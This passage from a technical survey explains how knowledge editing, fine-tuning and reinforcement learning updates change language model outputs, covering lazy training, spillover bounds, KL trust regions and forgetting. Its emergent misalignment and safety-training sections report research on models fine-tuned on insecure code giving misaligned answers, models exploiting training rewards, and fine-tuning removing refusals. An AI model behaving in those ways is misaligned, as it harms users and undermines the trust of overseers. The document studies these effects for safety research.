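Exact preservation therefore cannot explain why AlphaEdit withstands so many edits. The penalty on the size of its updates seems to matter a great deal. When Ren and colleagues raised this penalty from 1 to 10, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success after all the ZsRE edits rose from 37% to 67%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, success was close to zero at both settings. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* likewise found that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than the other methods it tested, but that it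 too eventually destroys the model's general abilities.

The methods that have made the most edits rescale each update using statistics accumulated over the whole sequence of edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), one such method, StableEdit, remained stable at around 400,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while a similar method, UltraEdit, degraded more noticeably. This is hundreds of times as many edits as Ren and colleagues made, and they tested neither method. Collapse after about 1,000 edits therefore depends on the update rule and is not inherent to weight editing.

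## Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fact editing calculates an update to one or a few matrices. Fine-tuning instead runs gradient descent on a set of examples, often changing every layer, until the model's outputs on those examples are close to the desired ones. The model's outputs on other inputs usually change too, and ordinary fine-tuning does not check them.

### The error of the first-order estimate

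The first-order estimate of the output change is JΔθ, where J is the Jacobian at the original weights. Its error depends on how fast the Jacobian changes. If moving the weights a distance t changes the Jacobian by at most βt in spectral norm, then

‖true change − JΔθ‖ ≤ (β/2) ‖Δθ‖².

We can derive this bound by dividing the straight path from the old weights to the new ones into many short steps. A fraction s of the way along, the Jacobian differs from J by at most βs‖Δθ‖, so a step of size ds adds an error of at most βs‖Δθ‖² ds. Since s averages ½ over the path, the total error is at most ½β‖Δθ‖².

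For the network with two weights and output w₂w₁x, the Jacobian at x = 1 is (w₂, w₁). It moves as far as the weights do, so β = 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives ‖Δθ‖² = 0.02 and an error bound of 0.01, which equals the actual error found earlier.

Halving an update halves the estimate but quarters the error bound, so the estimate becomes relatively more accurate as updates shrink. The bound doesn't apply where a ReLU unit switches on or off, because no finite β exists there.

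### Lazy training

Training updates the weights many times, and the Jacobian may change along the way. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term "lazy training" for cases where the Jacobian changes so little that the network behaves like its first-order estimate throughout training.

For a network with one output, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, x and x′. If the output at x′ is too high by r, a gradient step on the squared loss at x′ with a small learning rate η changes the output at x by about −ηrK(x, x′). The kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects the output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.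 Their proof covers fully connected networks with random initial weights and a smooth nonlinear activation function.

Chizat and colleagues give a more general condition for the squared loss. Let r be the difference between the initial outputs and their targets, and let H contain the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if

κ = ‖r‖ ‖H‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. For a single output, this follows from the error bound above. The shortest update that corrects the output to first order has length |r|/‖J‖. If ‖H‖ stays at most β, the error is at most βr²/(2‖J‖²), which is a fraction βr/(2‖J‖²) of the intended change, or half of κ.

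Suppose both weights in the two-weight network are 10 and the output must rise from 100 to 101. Then κ is 1/200, and the first-order update raises the output by 1.0025 instead of 1. If both weights are 1 and the output must rise from 1 to 2, κ is 1/2, and the update raises the output by 1.25.

κ can be small either because the outputs are already near their targets or because the Jacobian is large compared with its rate of change. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the outputs of almost any smooth model by a large number makes training lazy if the initial outputs are zero. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, object that this result does not explain lazy training in the wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, whose initial outputs are not zero. In those networks, the second derivatives shrink as the width grows.

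The simplest example has one input x and m hidden tanh units. Its output is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by +1 or −1, divided by √m. If only the first layer's weights change and |x| is at most 1, ‖H‖ is at most 0.77/√m. With 10,000 units, that bound is 0.0077, so the first-order approximation is off by at most about 0.004 for an update of length 1. The gradient's length does not shrink this way as m grows.

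Liu and colleagues also warn against describing the weight change in such networks as small. Each weight may move by only about 1/√m, but the length of the whole update does not shrink as the width m grows. That length is at least the required output change divided by the largest gradient norm on the path from the old weights to the new ones.

Wide networks do not always train lazily. Liu and colleagues show that a nonlinear function at the output or a single narrow layer can prevent lazy training, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes infinitely wide networks that are not lazy. Networks trained from scratch perform much better when training is not lazy. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues found that a widened VGG-11 image classifier reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training but 61.7% when they forced training to be lazy. For a widened ResNet, the accuracies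 were 91.0% and 56.7%.

### Pretrained language models

Fine-tuning is more likely to be lazy because a pretrained model may already give nearly the right outputs, which makes ‖r‖ small. Adding a prompt can help by making the task resemble pretraining. For example, to classify a review as positive or negative, one can add "It was" followed by a blank and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) prove that such fine-tuning can be lazy if a suitable prompt lets an infinitely wide pretrained model solve the task perfectly before fine-tuning. A new output layer with random weights does not satisfy this assumption. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning with prompts was often close to lazy, but not always.

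Some of the supporting evidence is indirect. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) compares fine-tuning with regression on the fixed tangent kernel, using 1 to 1,000 training examples. The two methods' test scores had a correlation of 0.97 across training sizes. But both scores rise with more data, and two models with similar scores can give different answers.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, directly compared the outputs of a fine-tuned model with those of its linearised version. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains low-rank updates to selected matrices. They added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the original weights. The table gives their results on SST-2, a sentiment task. The gap is the distance between the two models' outputs.

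| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 2.519 | 1.589 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.292 |
| Gap in outputs | 2.791 | 3.397 | 3.217 | 2.303 | 1.712 |
| KL divergence | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.433 | 0.320 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer together. The strongest penalty made the update 8.6 times shorter but reduced the gap between them by only 39%. If the gap were just the first-order error with a constant β, it would have fallen about 74-fold. The linearised model has its own trained weights, so the gap may also reflect differences between the two training runs. Even so, the results do not show that the first-order estimate predicts this model's outputs accurately.

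They also prove an upper bound on the gap, but for a fixed penalty the bound keeps growing with training time. The bound is positive even for a model that is exactly linear in its weights, although such a model has no first-order error.

### Tangent-space overlap

Researchers studying lazy training usually use the fact that the weights move little to show that training succeeds. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to prove a lower bound on spillover, which is how much fine-tuning a model on m examples changes its outputs on a separate set of evaluation inputs.

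The definitions are simplest for a model with one output. Each training example has a gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the output for that example fastest. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all linear combinations of the m examples' gradients at the original weights. Each gradient descent step on the squared loss is a linear combination of the current gradients, weighted by the errors on the examples, so if the gradients stay constant, the total weight change lies in the tangent space.

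Now consider moving the weights a unit distance in some direction v in this space. To first order, the mean squared change in the output over the evaluation inputs is

vᵀKv, where K is the average of JₓᵀJₓ over those inputs

and Jₓ is the Jacobian at input x. The tangent-space overlap γ is the square root of the smallest value that vᵀKv takes for any unit direction v in the tangent space. So every update in the tangent space changes the evaluation outputs by a root-mean-square amount of at least γ per unit of length, to first order.

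The overlap measures output change per unit of weight change. It is therefore not a proportion between 0 and 1, despite its name, and evaluation inputs with larger gradients can have a larger overlap.

### Why fitting the examples changes other outputs

For a model that is linear in its weights, the lower bound can be derived in four steps. Let r be the vector of output changes needed on the training examples, and let σ be the spectral norm of the matrix J_S, whose rows are the examples' gradients.

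1. Gradient descent only adds combinations of the examples' gradients, so Δθ lies in the tangent space.
2. Fitting the examples requires J_S Δθ = r. Since ‖J_S Δθ‖ is at most σ‖Δθ‖, the update must have length at least ‖r‖/σ.
3. By the definition of overlap, the root-mean-square change on the evaluation inputs is at least γ‖Δθ‖.
4. That change is therefore at least γ‖r‖/σ.

Awasthi and colleagues define the spillover loss as half the mean squared change, so this loss is at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ)². Their published derivation of the linear case omits the factor of ½.

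For example, suppose a model's output is the dot product of its two weights with the input. Fine-tuning must raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, so gradient descent raises the first weight by 1. The output for the evaluation input (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6. Since γ is 0.6 and both σ and ‖r‖ are 1, the bound equals the actual change. For the evaluation input (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the output does not change.

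The length of the update does not determine the spillover. If all the gradients were 100 times as large, the update would be 1/100 as long, but γ and σ would both be 100 times as large, so the spillover would be the same.

As in the earlier examples with several inputs, a longer update can cause less spillover. The update (1, −0.75) also fits the training example but leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent cannot produce this update, because the gradient for (1, 0) has no component along the second weight. Some methods for training a model on a series of tasks constrain the updates to reduce this kind of spillover.

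### The theorem for nonlinear models

When a model is not linear in its weights, the gradients change during training, and the first-order estimate has an error. Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar lower bound under four assumptions:

- Gradient descent on the squared loss, with a small enough step size, converges to weights that fit the examples exactly.
- No example's gradient is a linear combination of the others, so the smallest singular value σ_min of J_S is positive.
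- Near the original weights, the Jacobian on the training examples changes at a rate of at most β_S. On the evaluation inputs, the root-mean-square change in the Jacobian per unit distance is at most β.
- The required change ‖r‖ is small enough compared with limits that depend on these quantities. Two of the limits are proportional to γσ_min⁴/(βσ³) and γσ_min⁴/(Λβ_Sσ²), where Λ is the largest root-mean-square response of the evaluation outputs to a unit movement in any direction.

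The spillover loss is then at least c(γ‖r‖/σ)², where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the model. The values of c and the constants in the limits on ‖r‖ are not calculated, so the theorem does not give a numerical guarantee for a particular model.

The proof shows that the two errors cannot cancel the linear effect if ‖r‖ is small enough. The linear effect is proportional to ‖r‖. The part of the update that leaves the original tangent space has a length of at most a constant multiple of ‖r‖². The first-order error on the evaluation inputs has a bound of the same form, because it depends on the square of the update's length.

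This lower bound therefore assumes that the weights move only a little, so that the Jacobian at the original weights remains accurate. Within that range, fitting the examples must change the evaluation outputs. The theorem does not apply to larger updates, which may cause more or less spillover.

If we know how sensitive the model is, we can put an upper limit on the spillover from a short update. By the first-order error bound, the root-mean-square change on the evaluation inputs is at most Λ‖Δθ‖ + (β/2)‖Δθ‖². But in the linear case, the model cannot fit the examples if a penalty keeps the update shorter than ‖r‖/σ.

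The fourth assumption may be hard to satisfy in practice, because the limits on ‖r‖ contain the fourth power of σ_min/σ. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated tangent kernels, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J_S, for 32 examples in several LoRA set-ups of RoBERTa. After adding 0.0001 to each eigenvalue, they found ratios of the largest to the smallest between about 10 and 11,618. Unequal singular values reduce the limits on ‖r‖ by the square of this ratio, which is about 90 at the low end and about 135 million at the high end.

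The bound also weakens as training examples are added, because each new example can enlarge the tangent space and γ is the smallest response over all directions in it. Suppose a linear model with three weights must raise its output for (1, 0, 0) by 1 and keep its output for (0, 1, 0) unchanged. The output for the evaluation input (0.6, 0, 0.8) still rises by 0.6. But the tangent space now includes the direction (0, 1, 0), which does not change the output for the evaluation input, so γ is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover.

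### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the explanation on linear models, two-layer ReLU networks and a network with a single attention layer. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from two groups of inputs, A and B. They then changed the labels of between 8 and 100 examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

In one set of experiments, each group lay near its own six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions the groups shared varied from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the mean squared change on B rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The measured tangent-space overlap rose with the number of shared directions.

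These results count against the idea that spillover depends on the distance between inputs. Both groups had a mean of zero, so the average squared distance between an input from A and one from B was the same however many directions the groups shared. Yet spillover in the linear model grew 60-fold.

In a second set of experiments, both groups again had a mean of zero, but the inputs in B had a larger variance. Spillover increased as B's inputs moved further from A's, so distant inputs are not necessarily safe from it. However, this comparison is weaker evidence about direction, because the distant inputs were also longer. Greater length by itself makes a linear model's outputs move further.

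Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty on the distance from the original weights. In the attention model with 100 fine-tuning examples, this made the updates much smaller, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. To check whether the edited task was too hard to learn on B, they included examples from B in fine-tuning, and the attention model fitted both groups well.

The experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates can leave the tangent space. This suggests the link between overlap and spillover may hold beyond the theorem's assumptions, at least in models of this size.

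### Emergent misalignment

Large language models can show much more surprising spillover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to respond with insecure code. The resulting model answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values, and it also gave misaligned answers in other contexts. They use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on a broad range of inputs.

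They saw the effect in many models, most clearly in GPT-4o. It also occurred in base models, which have not been through the usual training to act as assistants. The rate of misaligned answers depended strongly on both the training data and the format of the conversation:

| Fine-tuning data | Model labelled as an assistant | Model labelled as a second user |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 2.6% | 1.6% |
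| Insecure code | 58.2% | 5.6% |

Narrow fine-tuning on secure code produced little spillover of this kind. Betley and colleagues conclude that the spillover occurs only if the training data implicitly contains malicious intent. It increased with more training examples, but not with repeated passes through the same examples. Putting examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, did not reproduce it.

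The misalignment appeared gradually during training and was more common on inputs that resembled the training data, such as requests to answer in Python. Tangent-space overlap could explain this if similar inputs have similar gradients, but the misalignment could also simply depend on how similar the inputs are. Some of the fine-tuned models also became less coherent, so a misalignment rate is hard to interpret without a measure of answer quality.

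Betley and colleagues list follow-up studies including *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, in which Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with rank-one updates. Restricting the rank of an update is therefore not enough to prevent broad changes in behaviour. Awasthi and colleagues cite further reports of emergent misalignment in reasoning models and in models that learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards. They also describe a case in which harmless-looking fine-tuning, on the use of archaic bird names, led a model to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

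### Loss of safety training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Awasthi and colleagues cite several studies in which a few malicious examples, or in some cases entirely benign ones, were enough to do this. Qi and colleagues (2024) say in the title of one of these studies that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to".

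A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model may give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues report that their emergently misaligned models had not simply unlearned how to refuse.

Some of these changes are partly reversible. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracts one weight update from the other. Adding the difference to a model's weights or subtracting it from them changes how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Fine-tuning on specific tasks had made models more sycophantic and less likely to refuse harmful requests. The method partly reversed both changes while keeping the improvement on the tasks.

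### Overlap in large language models

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap could explain both emergent misalignment and the loss of safety training. But they measured overlap only in their small models, and they say a more detailed study is needed to confirm the explanation in real language models. The theorem also does not cover cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train language models.

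Overlap alone is unlikely to explain the difference between secure and insecure code. Overlap depends on the training inputs and the original weights but not on the labels, so two data sets with the same inputs and different labels have the same overlap. Any difference in their spillover must come from r, the output changes that training requires. A model that already writes mostly secure code may need only a small r to fit the secure examples. In a language model, though, the earlier words of an answer are part of the input for later words, so the overlap could differ somewhat between secure and insecure answers to the same prompts.

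The theorem also limits only the size of the output change. A change of a given size could make answers malicious or merely reword them, and γ does not distinguish between the two.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports preliminary evidence that comparing fine-tuning updates with an "evil" direction in weight space could detect emergent misalignment. This comparison measures the direction of an update, whereas overlap measures how strongly the evaluation outputs respond to the training gradients.

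Measuring overlap looks practical for small language models. Every direction in the tangent space is a combination of the training gradients, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients, including the gradients for the evaluation inputs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues took between 33 and 245 seconds, depending on the data set, to calculate such products for 32 training examples and about 36,800 LoRA weights in RoBERTa. With thousands of training examples, the calculation would be much larger, and the smallest response could be close to zero even if fine-tuning changed many other answers. The average response over the tangent space, or the response along the actual update, might then predict spillover better than γ.

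## Reinforcement learning with a limit on output change

Many reinforcement learning methods limit the change in a model's outputs directly instead of limiting the weight update. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score called a reward for each, and learns to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to each action it could take. For a language model, an action is a token or a whole answer.

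### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

The usual measure of output change is the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outputs, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. If p gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(p‖q) is 0.51 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.37.

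For a small weight update, the KL divergence is approximately a quadratic function of Δθ. Let p_θ(y) be the probability of output y for a given input, and let g be the gradient of ln p_θ(y) with respect to the weights and H its matrix of second derivatives. The derivation has three steps:

1. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of ln p_θ(y) − ln p_{θ+Δθ}(y) over outputs y drawn from the old model.
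2. Expanding the second logarithm to second order turns this into −(average g)·Δθ − ½ Δθᵀ(average H)Δθ.
3. The probabilities add up to 1 at any weights. Differentiating that sum once shows that the average of g is zero. Differentiating it again shows that the average of −H equals the average of ggᵀ, which is the Fisher information matrix F.

The result is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

For a model with softmax outputs, the KL divergence caused by a small change in the logits is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00125. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same change gives about 0.00005.

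Updates of equal length can therefore have very different KL divergences. In the earlier rescaling example, the two networks had weights (1, 1) and (0.01, 100), and adding 0.1 to the first weight raised the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first network and from 1 to 11 in the second. If that output is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" stays at 0, the KL divergences are 0.00097 and 2.38 nats, a ratio of about 2,500. The quadratic formula gives 9.8 nats for the second network, about four times the actual value, because it is accurate only for small changes.

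Rescaling a network does not affect the KL divergence, which depends only on the outputs. An update of 0.001 in the second network raises the logit to 1.1, as an update of 0.1 does in the first, so the KL divergence is again 0.00097. The corresponding entry of F is 10,000 times as large in the second network, which exactly offsets the smaller step.

The same dependence appears in robot control, where a policy may draw a number such as a motor's torque from a normal distribution. If the mean moves by m and the standard deviation σ stays fixed, the KL divergence is exactly m²/(2σ²), and *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) uses this formula. Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats if σ is 1 and 0.5 nats if σ is 0.1.

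### Trust regions

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) based a training method, TRPO, on this measure. They wanted to know how far a policy can move in one step before the estimate of its improvement, L, becomes unreliable. L is calculated from the situations the old policy encounters, but a changed policy will encounter different ones.

Let η be the policy's expected total reward, with each later step's reward multiplied by a further factor γ below 1. The advantage of an action is how much more total reward it leads to than the old policy's average in that situation, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. Schulman and colleagues prove that

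η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

and KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. One of their proofs pairs the choices of the two policies so that they agree as often as possible. L already accounts for the first disagreement, so the error comes only from cases with two or more.

This bound contains no weight norm, but C is very large. It is 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. TRPO allows an average KL divergence of 0.01 per step. Even if no situation exceeded that value, the bound would subtract 396, while L could rise by at most 20. With these values of γ and ε, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if KL_max is below about 0.000026, roughly 400 times smaller than 0.01.

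Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, and their algorithm departs from the theorem in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. It applies this limit to the average over sampled situations, since limiting the maximum would impose a separate constraint for every situation. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. They could test a limit on the maximum only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the algorithm learned somewhat more slowly than with a limit on the average.

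Later papers partly closed this gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derive guarantees for the average KL divergence, but these guarantees only limit how much worse a step can make the policy.

TRPO nevertheless worked well in simulation, learning to make simple robots swim, hop and walk. A method with the same quadratic approximation but a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. Schulman and colleagues point out that replacing the KL limit with a limit on the Euclidean length of the update gives the ordinary policy gradient method, so the two approaches differ only in how they measure a step.

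The theorem still motivates methods for language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states it with the maximum over prompts, then limits an average over sampled answers.

### KL penalties in language models

Language model training often combines two limits on output change. One is measured from the model just before the current update, as in TRPO. The other is measured from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, to keep many small updates from adding up to a large change.

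Clipping is now the usual way to limit how far training moves a model's output probabilities from their old values. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes it as a proxy for a trust region. If the clipping threshold is 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.5, raising that probability above 0.6 does not improve the training objective any further. The probability can still rise above 0.6, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

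The second limit is a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this penalty discourages a model trained from human preferences from moving too far from the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the standard method subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, adds it directly to the loss. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others.

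Training estimates the penalty from the sampled tokens. For each token, *iGRPO* (2026) uses ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This estimate is never negative, and its average over tokens drawn from the current model equals the KL divergence. For a token with probability 0.5 under the reference model and 0.4 under the current model, the estimate is 0.027.

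A penalty discourages output change but doesn't cap it. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the original model answered correctly once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would be correct 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence would be about 13.8 nats, but the penalty would be only 0.69.

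Some researchers now omit the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* sets β to zero, citing 2025 work that found better performance without it. The evidence on whether omitting the penalty does harm is mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0 on Llama and Qwen models. The balance between gains on the new task and losses on other tasks was similar, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. *APO* (2025) found that a model that handles both images and text learned mathematical reasoning faster without the penalty, but did worse on general benchmarks and later began to lose some of its reasoning ability.

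### RL's Razor

If models forget little without a penalty, something else must be limiting the change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model. They compared GRPO, without any KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on given answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method they tried many training settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened the old abilities as it improved performance on the new task, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

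To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network that they could train to convergence many times. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures and fitted a quadratic curve to predict it from each of several measures. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

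| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation shift, Euclidean length | 0.55 |
| Activation shift, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

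They measured the KL divergence on the new task, so they could predict forgetting without data from the old task, the clothing pictures. In the language models, the R² for the KL divergence was lower, at 0.71.

The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because the quadratic formula makes this measure an approximation to the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, where the forgetting occurred, yet the measure predicted forgetting less well than the KL divergence on the new task did. The updates may have been too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

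Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which is called on-policy training. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. Sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones gives those two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Of all distributions that give wrong answers zero probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, 0.69 nats. Supervised training on examples that always use the second answer would pull the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away.

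Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and for a convex family of policies, policy gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. However, the set of distributions a neural network can represent is generally not convex. The theorem also uses the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, while the divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting slightly better.

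Two experiments support their explanation. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels that gave the smallest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The second experiment, on the science task, tested the effects of on-policy training and of using wrong answers as negative examples separately. The two on-policy methods had similarly small KL divergences whether or not they used negative examples, and both caused less forgetting than the two methods trained on fixed answers.

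### Disputes over forgetting

Later tests of the link between KL divergence and forgetting gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy training reduces forgetting, but report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set, but on another, a larger KL divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither result is strong. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless assumes the link in its theory of forgetting.

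Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the claim that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from the settings used for supervised fine-tuning. In one such comparison, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general knowledge test. Supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 percentage points on the test but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Joshi and colleagues repeated the supervised training with different settings and matched GRPO's performance with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the old ones.

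Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate in one comparison, which reduced forgetting but did not reach the same performance on the new task. Joshi and colleagues' results also vary by task. On bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while an on-policy method called self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. So careful settings narrow the difference but don't always remove it.

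The choice of training answers also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B.

Joshi and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues disagree about the role of on-policy training, but both found weight distance a poor guide to forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured the weight change in three norms, in absolute and relative terms, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Some researchers still attribute forgetting to the size of the weight update. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changes weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests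 that fine-tuning therefore overwrites earlier learning.

### Sparse updates

Counting how many weights change is another way to measure an update. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates were sparse but almost full rank, and the changes were spread over nearly all the matrices. Training only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model.

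Reinforcement learning left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the large share of unchanged weights mainly to training on answers close to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues dispute that the sparsity comes from learning itself. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format BF16, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared. BF16 numbers are so widely spaced that rounding removes small changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Training usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the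 weights, where these small changes accumulate. If each step moves the 0.02 weight by 0.000001, its BF16 value stays the same for dozens of steps.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured changes in both the BF16 and 32-bit copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights during training. At each synchronisation, fewer than 1% of the BF16 weights had changed, but a much larger share of the 32-bit weights had.

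The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the counting rule. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 numbers are closer together than that, so some real changes in small weights did not count. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a threshold that depends on each weight's size and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave more weights unchanged in stored BF16 models, but this does not mean that most weights receive no update during training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights also falls as training continues.

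Nor would a truly sparse update guarantee similar outputs, since removing one super weight was enough to ruin Llama-7B.

### What a small KL divergence permits

A limit on KL divergence avoids these problems with measuring weights, and it gives a real guarantee for a given prompt. Pinsker's inequality, in the form that *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, is

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs. If the KL divergence for a whole answer is 0.001 nats, the probability of any kind of answer can change by at most about 2.2 percentage points.

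KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average of 0.001 nats per token over 2,000 tokens gives 2 nats for the whole answer. At this value, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance (TV) by √(2/2) = 1, which holds for any two distributions. A sharper inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still allows 0.93. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 using Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence over the whole answer must be at most 0.02 nats, or an average of 0.00001 per token.

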